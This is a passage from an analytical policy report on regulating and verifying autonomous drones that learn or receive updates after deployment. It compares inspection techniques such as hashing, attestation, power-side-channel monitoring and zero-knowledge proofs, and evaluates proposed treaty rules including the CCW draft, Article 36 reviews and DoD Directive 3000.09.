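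Testing takes time as well as money. If an update stayed useful for 12 weeks before the enemy countered it, two weeks of testing would use up a sixth of that period, and six weeks would use up half. An army under attack will be tempted to test less, and its soldiers will then discover the faults in the field. Little public information exists on what armies spend on retesting, so it is hard to say whether the expense would make governments more willing to accept a limit.

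### Armies that are organising around adaptation

Limits become harder to accept once organisations, careers and budgets depend on a weapon. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would become the US military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each of the armed services will set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

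According to an internal memo of 30 November, the Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January and wants the command to start operating by 1 October 2027. The memo also covers new career fields for robotics. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the approved mission includes using cheap unmanned systems to "operationalize adaptation". Congress must authorise a new combatant command, though the memo notes that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

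"Adaptation" here probably means buying, modifying and updating drones quickly, and nothing in the memo suggests that the command depends on weapons that learn by themselves. A ban on on-board learning might therefore have little effect on the command at first. A limit on updates would interfere with the work the Pentagon is creating it to do, and the four-star officer in charge would have good reason to oppose one. The difference between the effects of these two restrictions may shrink if the command starts to buy systems that learn during long missions.

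Russia and Ukraine have each created a separate branch for unmanned systems. In 2020 China officially made "intelligentization", the adoption of AI and other advanced technologies, one of its goals for modernising its armed forces by 2035. Mishra and colleagues point out that Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with the security services on request. The 2035 goal is evidence of ambition, but it doesn't show how often Chinese engineers update a fielded weapon.

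Mishra and colleagues cite estimates that worldwide military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023 and will reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The forecast implies growth of about 33% a year after 2023. But militaries also use AI for logistics, maintenance and intelligence, so these totals don't measure spending on weapons that adapt.

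## Technical tests of whether an inspector can detect changed software

An inspector examining a drone might want to know whether it carries the software its owner declared, whether it still behaves within agreed limits, and whether anyone trained it in a forbidden way. A tool that can check one of these may be useless for the others. Most of the best demonstrations of such tools date from the second half of 2026, and nearly all ran on data-centre chips or in simulation.

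Inspectors can't yet predict what a model will do by examining its internals. Fujimoto and Benz think that methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

### Is this the declared software?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash, that can be used to identify the file. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt 2021), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, gives the example of the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become 64 characters. The calculation is fast, and the same file always gives the same hash. It is hard to reconstruct the file from its hash, and in practice no two files have the same hash. A small change to the file changes the hash completely.

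An inspector can therefore keep a record of a rival's software without holding a copy of it. The two sides hash the drone's files on a first visit and again on a later one. If the hashes match, the files are identical to those on the first visit.

Comparing hashes works well for frozen software but badly for software that learns. Changing one parameter out of millions alters about half of the hash's 256 bits, and so does replacing the whole model. The inspector can tell that something changed, but not how much or whether it matters. If a treaty banned all on-board learning, that may be enough, because any unannounced change would be a violation. If a treaty allowed some learning, a lawful drone could fail the comparison after every flight. The nano-drones that learned faces would have needed a new hash every 10.5 seconds. The hash would also have to cover the drone's stored notes.

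An inspector can trust a hash only if they can trust the machine that calculates it. Engineers address this with remote attestation, which *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes as an exchange of cryptographic messages that lets a trusted verifier check the software on a distant machine. In a typical design, a chip on the drone holds a small program that nobody can alter. When the drone starts, this program hashes the next piece of software before running it, that piece hashes the one after it, and so on. The chip then signs the list of hashes together with a random number that the verifier has just sent, so the drone can't reuse an old answer. Some schemes can check a whole swarm at once.

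A check at start-up doesn't cover what the drone learns afterward, so the chip would have to repeat the check during use. Mittelsteadt suggests a "hashing device" that periodically hashes a weapon's code and broadcasts the result to an observer, but calls the device theoretical.

The harder problem is that in arms control, the drone's owner is the party under inspection and would also supply the hardware. Owners normally use attestation to protect their own machines from hackers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable state tampering with a chip. Even for data centres, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that secure hardware that could prove a deployed model is the tested one was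 one to four years away, and left open whether existing chips would be enough.

Cankaya and colleagues propose tapping every cable that enters or leaves a data centre instead of relying on the trusted chip. A device would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, who could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would let the owner see exactly what the inspector receives. The same approach could log an army's updates to its drones. The device is still only a design, but its inventors expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

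Outsiders can also notice a change without access to the files. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored commercial language models through the scores they give to possible next words. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 access points run by seven companies. Two of the companies replied that they couldn't share details. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the words a model produces. It looks for prompts where the model's top answers are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the parameters can then change the answer. The method was nearly as accurate as methods that use the scores, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best method that doesn't use them.

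An inspector could do the same with a drone by keeping a set of pictures that its model scores almost equally as "tank" and "truck". But those pictures would help an enemy design disguises, so the transparency-security trade-off would be severe. The method is also poorly suited to a language model at headquarters, because an army is unlikely to let a rival send the model questions.

A computer's use of electricity also changes with the work it does. Mittelsteadt proposed a weapon-mounted sensor that would record the electronics' radio emissions while they ran approved code and raise an alarm if the pattern changed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026) tested a similar method on one data-centre chip. Kimpson clamped a probe to the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of the permitted work, which was running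 a small language model or standing idle, and flagged anything else. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that it was scored on, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

The test conditions were much easier than those on a drone. The chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. In another check, the monitor used a short reference recorded on one day and flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A drone in flight does far more varied work than this chip did. Mittelsteadt also warns that jamming equipment, power lines and the ageing of circuits could disturb the readings.

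Mittelsteadt also lists models that alter themselves as an unsolved problem for such sensors, because a model's normal pattern may keep shifting. This matters less if learning is banned outright, because the inspector is then looking for training, which has its own recognisable pattern. But a drone that adapts by writing notes to its memory performs no training step, so a current probe would probably miss the change.

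### Does it still behave within limits?

An inspector who can't tell what a change means from the files can instead test what the drone does. Suppose a treaty says that a drone must not select a civilian vehicle as a target, and let *p* be the chance that it does so in a randomly chosen test. The chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%. So after 3,000 tests without a failure, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

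The drone's true error rate may be much lower than 0.1%, but the tests can't show it. At 0.1%, the drone would wrongly select about ten vehicles in 10,000 engagements. To lower the limit to one in a million, the inspector would need three million clean tests, which only a simulator could supply. A single failure in *n* tests raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the inspector would then need about 4,700 tests to support the same 0.1% limit.

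The same arithmetic applies to other kinds of checking. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 randomly chosen checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that falsifies 0.1% of its records. Some of Kimpson's results are imprecise by the same arithmetic. The monitor raised no false alarms in 0.475 hours of running the language model, which puts the upper limit on the false alarm rate at 3/0.475, or about 6.3 an hour.

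The rule holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand frames from one video of one tank count as little more than one test. If the test scenes contain no tyre-covered vehicles, the 0.1% bound does not cover such vehicles. The bound can therefore stop applying when the enemy starts using a new disguise, even if the software has not changed.

The 3,000 test results also stop being valid when the software changes, because they describe the earlier model. The face-recognising network became much less accurate as it learned new faces, so its earlier score poorly predicted its later one. If ten drones learn separately, the inspector needs 3,000 tests for each, or 30,000 in total, to learn as much about every drone as 3,000 tests would reveal if all ten shared one frozen model. A drone that learns every night would need 3,000 new test flights every day, which would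 take 50 hours at a minute each.

Showing the model stored pictures is much quicker. A drone could be tested on a sealed set of 3,000 pictures after each learning session and return to its old parameters if it got any wrong. But the more often it used the same set, the less a pass would mean, because the drone would keep whichever changes happened to do well on those pictures.

The inspector could instead test the learning procedure by running 3,000 copies of the drone in a simulator, giving each a different plausible history of missions, and then testing each copy once. If none fails, the 0.1% limit applies to drones that have learned from similar histories. This seems the most promising way to get a meaningful limit for a system that is allowed to learn. Its weakness is that in war the enemy influences what the drone sees and has a strong incentive to supply a history that nobody simulated.

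A mathematical proof can cover cases that no one has tested. For some networks, a program can prove that changing every pixel in a picture of a fire engine by up to a small fixed amount will not make "tank" score higher than "fire engine." Checking such a proof ordinarily requires the model's parameters. A zero-knowledge proof removes this requirement by convincing the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

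*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. The owner first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, fixes the parameters without disclosing them, and then proves that the committed model has the property. For a network of 2.9 million parameters that reads handwritten digits, one proof took just under four minutes on a single processor core, and checking it took about 10 seconds. Versions of the network with other internal functions took five and a half minutes. Without the secrecy, the same check takes under half a second. The test program left out the final layer of cryptography that hides the data. Its designers expect that layer to add only a small constant factor.

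A proof of this kind would let a rival check a drone's model without being able to search its parameters for disguises that fool it, although the owner would still have to disclose the network's general structure. However, each proof covers only one picture and those within ε of it, and proofs for a hundred pictures would take more than six hours on one core. Putting tyres on a tank changes its picture by far more than ε, so the proof does not cover that disguise. The method also fails to prove some true statements. Each proof applies to one fixed set of parameters, so a single learning step makes all the proofs out of date.

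*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of cryptography to ordinary testing. The owner commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the owner can't tune the model to them. The owner then proves what score the committed model achieves. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second. For a drone, this method could give the inspector one overall score on 3,000 pictures without the answer for each, so the inspector would learn much less about which disguises work.

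### Was it trained in a forbidden way?

A treaty might allow a drone's model to change but forbid certain kinds of training, such as training on board or on pictures of people. An inspector would then need evidence of how the model was trained. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that developers keep a transcript of each training run, with its settings, the order of the data and copies of the parameters saved along the way. The inspector picks only a few segments to check, because repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. For each segment, the inspector starts from the saved parameters, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

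In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer first hashes the saved copies, and a random number generated afterward determines which segments the inspector repeats. If the inspector checks 50 of a transcript's 1,000 segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment is about 93% when 50 are false, but only 5% when one is. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore adds tests for odd patterns across the whole record, which take less computation than repeating segments.

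Even an honest repeat of a training run may not match the original exactly. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips add numbers in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation comes out as 0 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.0020 on another. Over a long run, such differences accumulate and produce different parameters. An inspector who has to accept an approximate match can't rule out small undeclared changes.

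Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, made the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter language model reproducible by fixing the order of every calculation, which reduced speed somewhat. Anyone can now repeat any step of the training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits, and the whole run ends in a single hash. This is the strongest demonstration of a checkable training history so far, but it depends on the developers having published everything, including the training data, which an army would not do.

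Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle keep the data secret, but training is much harder to prove than a single answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. An early system described in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) took 16.7 seconds to prove a 1.5-second calculation on a small image network. According to Liang and colleagues, a later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a larger image network. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days to prove. Liang and colleagues therefore prove how the finished model performs and leave out how it was trained.

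Inspectors could also look for training as it happens. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a current probe to tell training from other work on one data-centre chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their program was 97% accurate on models that weren't used to develop it. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip's power use dips briefly when it updates the model's parameters after each round of calculations.

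A single meter on a building's power supply might be enough to detect large training runs. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) built a detector that looks for this pattern. In simulated five-minute recordings, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If inspectors treated each recording separately, that rate would produce almost three false alarms a day at every site. Still, as recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that no published study had measured false alarms for this kind of detection.

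None of this would catch a drone that trains itself, because the training takes so little computing. Suppose the attack drone retrains on 10,000 pictures of tyre-covered tanks and goes through them ten times. At 3×10¹⁰ arithmetic operations per picture on each pass, nearly three times what a common small image model called ResNet18 needs, the total is 3×10¹⁵ operations. A small computing module that sustains 3×10¹² operations a second would finish in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

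If a treaty required states to report training runs above 10²³ operations, this session would fall below the threshold by a factor of about 33 million. If 10,000 drones each ran one such session a day, they would together take about nine years to reach it.

Measurements on real hardware suggest that 17 minutes is optimistic but not absurd. In *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator*, Piechocki, Capotondi and Kraft (2026) retrained the last layer of ResNet18 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computing module. Each picture took 13.7 milliseconds, so 100,000 picture passes would take about 23 minutes. But retraining every layer takes much more arithmetic, and the module ran at only about a tenth of the speed assumed above. At that speed, retraining every layer would take around three hours, which an army could easily fit in overnight. With a cheaper computer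 and an add-on chip, retraining only the last layer would take ten minutes and use about one watt-hour, less than a tenth of what a phone battery holds.

The small scale helps inspectors, because anyone could repeat the drone's training session on a similar module in a few hours, whereas repeating the whole training of a large language model is too expensive for anyone. If the drone saved its starting parameters, its pictures and their order, and did its arithmetic in a fixed order as Open-1B did, an inspector could rerun the session and check that the resulting model had the same hash as the one now on board. This would make up for the hash's main weakness by explaining why the hash had changed. Ten thousand pictures at the size Piechocki and colleagues used take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card.

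No one seems to have publicly demonstrated this on a drone. It would work only for machines that survive their missions. The owner would also have to show the inspector the data its drones had collected, or use a much slower proof.

### Keeping part of the drone fixed

Mittelsteadt proposes a way to check whether AI can control a particular function, such as firing, which is a narrower question than whether a drone's software has changed. The proposal divides a machine into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume contain AI. A checkpoint controls which instructions may pass between them. An inspector would verify that only a person can order a strike by examining the weapon-release system and its checkpoint and tracing where the order to fire can come from. The drone's navigation and fuel systems can stay closed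 to inspectors.

Mittelsteadt didn't design the checkpoint for weapons that learn, but it may suit them better than the other CSET proposals do. The checkpoint can stay frozen while the model behind it keeps changing, so a hash of the checkpoint would stay valid. The checkpoint could also hold the mission parameters and block a strike outside the marked area, after the hour was up or beyond the permitted number of engagements, whatever the drone had learned. That comes close to the requirement in the deleted Geneva clause on mission parameters.

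The checkpoint couldn't enforce the limit on target types in the same way, because it relies on the learning model to identify tanks. If the model has come to label fire engines as tanks, the checkpoint will allow strikes on them. The checkpoint also needs the drone's position, which under jamming may come from another model in a closed zone. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way, and that routing every instruction through one point could slow a weapon down.

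CSET also proposed opening the machine to look for AI chips. It expected such chips to become a clear sign of AI, but acknowledged that small drones might manage without them. Piechocki and colleagues also ran their training on the ordinary processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobby computer. At 93 milliseconds per picture, 100,000 picture passes would take about two and a half hours. The absence of an AI chip therefore shows little about whether a drone can learn.

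The study also considers scrambling software so that inspectors can hold a copy and compare it line by line without understanding it. DARPA estimated at the time that an expert could undo the best scrambling in about a day.

### What has run on military hardware

Attestation has come closest to real use. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) describes HACMS, a DARPA research programme that produced a secure experimental drone with attestation built in. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) added an attestation program to two widely used drone autopilots running on emulated hardware. The program detected all three kinds of attack the researchers tried. It used about 14 megabytes of extra memory and added about a quarter of a millisecond of delay, which is small enough for most drones.

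Both projects aimed to protect a drone from outsiders. Neither tested whether its technique would work against the drone's owner, as an inspector would need it to. The DARPA-funded research behind Mittelsteadt's emissions sensor didn't test this either. It detected malicious software more than 99% of the time, but malware is something the owner also wants to find. Mittelsteadt assumes that a state with enough will and resources could deceive inspectors using any of these methods, and sees the methods' purpose as making cheating riskier and more expensive.

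| Method | Most realistic public trial | What a weapons inspection would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | An experimental drone | A chip that both rivals trust |
| Hashing all network traffic | None; a design by Cankaya and colleagues | A working device |
| Current probe | One data-centre chip | Recordings that cover everything a drone normally does |
| Power meter for a building | Simulated data | A trial at a real site; it would still miss on-board learning |
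| Zero-knowledge proof of behaviour | Small networks, such as one that reads digits | Properties that matter in combat, and a new proof after each change |
| Exact repeat of training | A language model with public data | A way to protect the data, and records that survive the mission |

Armies may have made more progress in secret. But a treaty could use a method only if the other side could examine it, as Soviet escorts did when American inspectors took the first neutron readings of Soviet missiles.

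## Proposed rules for weapons that change, compared

An inspector who detects changed software has found a violation only if a rule forbids the change. The proposed rules take seven main forms, and the same change can break one while complying with another.

Suppose the attack drone recognises only tanks in the evening. By morning its recognition model has changed, and it also gives a high "tank" score to armoured recovery vehicles, the tracked machines that tow damaged tanks. Either the drone retrained itself on pictures from its last flight, or engineers retrained the model on pictures of tyre-covered tanks and sent out a new file. Nobody meant to add recovery vehicles. The mission parameters still permit a strike on one tank inside the marked area within the hour.

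A recovery vehicle is military equipment, so striking one would usually be lawful, and the drone's owner might welcome the change. But the same process could have added farm tractors to the drone's targets.

### Rules about who makes the change

Banning on-board learning in target selection would stop the drone from changing how it picks out targets while in use. Existing law contains no such ban, and China's five-trait proposal of 2018 would have covered almost no learning drones. A ban on learning alone would be fairly clear if it also covered stored notes and rewritten code. Retraining on board would violate the ban, but loading the engineers' file would not, even if the two resulting models were identical.

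A softer rule would let the drone learn but require a person to approve every change before it takes effect. *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (2025), by the campaign group Article 36, lists preventing changes without meaningful human control as a core element of effective rules. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The order concerns interference by outsiders, but it suggests that the government sees some value in controlling changes to its own systems, which should make an approval rule easier to accept.

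Approving each change is practical when a fleet shares one model. If 10,000 drones each learn something different every night and an officer spends one minute on each change, the approvals take 167 hours, or a full eight-hour shift for 21 officers. An officer would also learn almost nothing from looking at a file of parameters for a minute. Merging the changes into one model requires only one approval, and the fleet then receives what the drones learned as an ordinary update.

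Engineers can approve a change carefully and still not understand it. If they tested the new file only on tanks, they could approve it without noticing the recovery vehicles and still comply with the rule. Article 36 also wanted users to adequately understand what a system may do in the setting where they use it, and considered this requirement one of two major elements missing from the November 2024 Geneva draft.

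### Freedom to adapt within fixed limits

The deleted Geneva clause, from the December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS, would have let a weapon adapt as long as it didn't significantly change its own mission parameters. This is probably the easiest of the restrictive rules for an army to accept, because a commander already wants a drone to stay inside its marked area.

Like Mittelsteadt's checkpoint, the rule works well for area and time but badly for target types. The list still permits only tanks, so read literally, the drone has kept to its limits even though it now counts more things as tanks. But if the limit is what the operators understood by "tank", the drone has enlarged it without permission.

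Drafters could settle this by attaching two sealed sets of pictures to the mission parameters, one that the model must accept and one that it must reject. The drone would then break the rule if the second set included recovery vehicles. But somebody would have to think of recovery vehicles in advance, and the pictures would help an enemy design disguises.

### When a changed weapon counts as new

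Another approach lets weapons change but requires new tests and a new legal review after a material modification. Its legal basis is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties, including Russia and China. The United States is not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

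Article 36 doesn't define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews counts existing weapons as new if a state modifies them in a way that alters their function, or if they have passed a review and are later modified. Whether the drone's function has changed depends on how the lawyers describe it. If they say its function is to destroy tanks, it needs a new review when it also attacks recovery vehicles, but if they say its function is to destroy armoured vehicles that its model recognises, the overnight change is part of normal operation.

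Lawyers also have to decide what they are reviewing when a weapon learns on board. They could treat every new set of parameters as a separate weapon, but no legal office could keep up with a fleet that changes every night. They could instead review the weapon together with its learning procedure and ask what it could plausibly become. That makes more sense, but it requires evidence about versions that don't exist yet, such as tests on simulated copies with different mission histories. A compromise would be to approve the learning procedure for a fixed list of target vehicle types and make the weapon return to its old parameters whenever a test shows that it accepts any other target.

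Article 36 gives rivals little reassurance because it doesn't oblige a state to publish its reviews or let anyone else check them, and each state decides for itself whether a modification is large enough to need a review. Campaigners want firmer duties, and in March 2026 Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* proposed turning one section of the Geneva draft's measures into legal requirements. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that a few participants in the January consultation wanted modifications to trigger new training and technical support as well, because developers continually update AI systems.

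### The American rule on retesting

The most detailed public rule of this kind is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The attack drone would need this approval because its operators choose a type of target and leave the drone to find one. Under the directive's definitions, "a particular model of tank" is too general to count as a target that an operator has selected.

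A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, so that it falls outside the scope of the earlier review. Officials compare the modified weapon with the version they approved, which in principle prevents an army from avoiding review by splitting one large change into 20 small ones. But an army can reduce the number of later reviews by asking for a broad approval at the start. For example, the recovery vehicles would probably be covered by an approval for armoured vehicles but not by one for tanks.

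Smaller changes are subject to a less strict rule. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must undergo appropriate testing, as directed by the Pentagon's test office, to ensure that critical safety features haven't degraded. The rule doesn't distinguish between changes made by engineers and changes the drone makes itself. Flying a drone that had retrained overnight, without testing it first, would therefore seem to break the rule.

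The directive also encourages adaptation. Testers must confirm that a weapon's software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and before the weapon is fielded, officials must confirm that engineers could quickly correct unintended behaviour. An American negotiator could therefore argue that a ban on updates would make weapons less safe, because an army couldn't repair a model that had begun to accept tractors as targets.

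The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the separate duties to test and to conduct a legal review. Non-lethal systems that act against equipment without physical force are exempt from the senior review, so a jammer that learns may never reach the senior officials. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't part of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

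The 2023 text is probably still in force. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed it as the latest version. On 5 June the White House ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the 2023 text's disputed definitions. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version by early December, but it could have issued one without publicity.

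The order also called for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it isn't clear whether retesting counts as one. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned a week later that adversaries might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. Congress could make the rule harder to weaken. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft that would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The same article reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the test office's funding, so fewer people might be left to apply a stricter rule.

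### Weapons whose effects nobody can predict

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

The argument starts from an attacker's existing duties to aim only at military objectives, to refrain from attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Each duty requires a judgement, before the attack, about what the weapon will do. A commander who can't predict what the drone will accept as a tank can't make that judgement. Additional Protocol I already treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker uses a weapon whose effects can't be limited as the law requires. In its August paper, the ICRC therefore presented the Geneva draft's provisions on anticipating effects and on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability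 as a way of putting existing law into practice.

Critics could object to this, as Russia did to most proposals, that existing law is enough. But the law on indiscriminate attacks mostly applies when somebody plans or carries out an attack, whereas an express ban on unpredictable weapons could stop an army from fielding one. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* adds that new rules would give developers clarity and spare them costly redesigns.

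Deciding how much prediction is sufficient is harder. A run of 3,000 tests without an error supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate, but two honest governments could disagree about whether that is good enough. Testers may also be able to predict how often a frozen network makes mistakes without knowing why it makes them.

The ICRC says that AI, particularly "non-deterministic AI", makes weapons exponentially less predictable, though "exponentially" is best read as a figure of speech. A frozen network that always gives the same answer to the same picture can still behave unexpectedly when the enemy changes its camouflage, while a drone that learns only within a short, well-tested list of vehicle types might be more predictable. The standard would therefore ban some learning weapons and some frozen ones, and permit others of both kinds.

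Operators who launched the drone without tests after it had retrained itself would probably violate this standard even if it hit a lawful target, because they couldn't have known which targets it would accept. The engineers' file is harder to judge because they did test it, but only on tanks.

The ICRC's working paper also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature" (summarised in ICRC 2026). These include a recovery vehicle that an army builds for war, but not a civilian pickup truck that soldiers have borrowed, which is a military objective only because of its use. A drone that learned to target such trucks would break the proposed rule even when existing law allowed the strike.

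### Rules that leave the software alone

States could also regulate features that outsiders can observe. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting the size, weight or payload of AI-enabled systems. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement among supplier states, already applies payload and range thresholds to exports, with its strictest controls on missiles and large drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Such a limit would not address the overnight change. It would reduce the damage a misguided drone could do, but it would restrict drones that never learn just as much.

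A limit on the area of use, such as a ban on autonomous drones over cities, would be visible too, but easier to break by accident. Lamberth and Scharre recall that Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. A jammed drone that drifts into a forbidden area could have a similar effect.

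A narrow ban would cover only the gravest uses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. Eight days before the committee finished its work, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, but the draft omits it.

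This ban would not affect the drone or its owner. It would also still allow a president to make the decision personally based on a warning from a model that engineers had retrained the week before. A stronger version would cover changes to early-warning software, but that would bring back the problems of defining a modification and checking for one.

The weakest option is to notify rivals of changes and incidents without limiting anything. The 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea did not limit the number of ships, but it gave the two navies agreed signals, rules for manoeuvring near each other and regular meetings about what had gone wrong. A hotline for autonomous weapons could help if a software fault sent a drone across a border in peacetime. The rival would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a state that had sent the drone deliberately would say the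 same thing. Records made at the time would help the rival judge. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but only for American use.

### The drone under each rule

The table shows how the seven forms and the ICRC's standard apply to the overnight change if the drone flies in the morning without further tests or approval.

| Rule | The drone retrained itself | Engineers sent the file | Who could know | What the owner loses by complying |
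|---|---|---|---|---|
| No on-board learning in target selection | Broken | Kept | The owner; a rival only by examining the drone | Adaptation while out of contact |
| Human approval of every change | Broken | Kept if someone approved the file | The owner; a rival only if it sees trustworthy records | Staff time and some speed |
| Adaptation within fixed mission parameters | Disputed, because the list still says "tank" | Disputed for the same reason | People at the scene, after a strike | Very little |
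| New tests and review after a material modification | Broken if the new vehicle type counts as material | The same, unless the review already covered it | The owner's testers and lawyers | Time, and the freedom to field untested changes |
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | Probably broken | Unclear | Mostly the owner | Any learning that it can't test well |
| Limits on range, payload or area | Kept | Kept | Anyone who can measure or track the drone | Useful drones, including ones that never learn |
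| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't arise for the drone | Nothing |
| Notification and hotlines | Nothing to break unless the owner promised notice | The same | Whoever the owner tells | Some secrecy |

Rivals would have the most trouble checking compliance with the rules that respond to changes in a weapon after deployment. Anyone can check the visible limits, but these ignore such changes. Rules on approval and review may still help a state avoid its own mistakes. An agreement between enemies based on those rules would need some of the technical methods that engineers have so far tried mainly in laboratories.

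The owner's loss also depends on how the fleet learns. If testing a changed model costs $500,000 and 10,000 drones share it, the cost is $50 a drone. If every drone learns something different and needs its own tests, each costs $500,000 to test. Vincent reports that the mission of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", or making the enemy spend more than the United States does. A command with that aim could afford to retest a shared model, but would find individual learning hard to afford under the same rule. A strict review rule might therefore discourage on-board learning almost as much as a ban would.

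### Consensus, a willing majority or a deal between powers

The CCW route keeps the major military powers in the negotiations and gives each of them a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this worked in November. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last night, the majority gave up the word "protocol", then accepted a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and then left the legal status open. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3.30 in the morning. Løvold wants states to pursue rules elsewhere and reports some of these events second-hand, but the adopted mandate matches the account.

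Russia's veto is strange because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could have let the others write one and never joined. It may expect that a protocol would put pressure on it anyway, or it may want to avoid a precedent. According to United Nations transcripts, Türkiye's delegate objected in September even to the expert group's work becoming a step towards a binding instrument.

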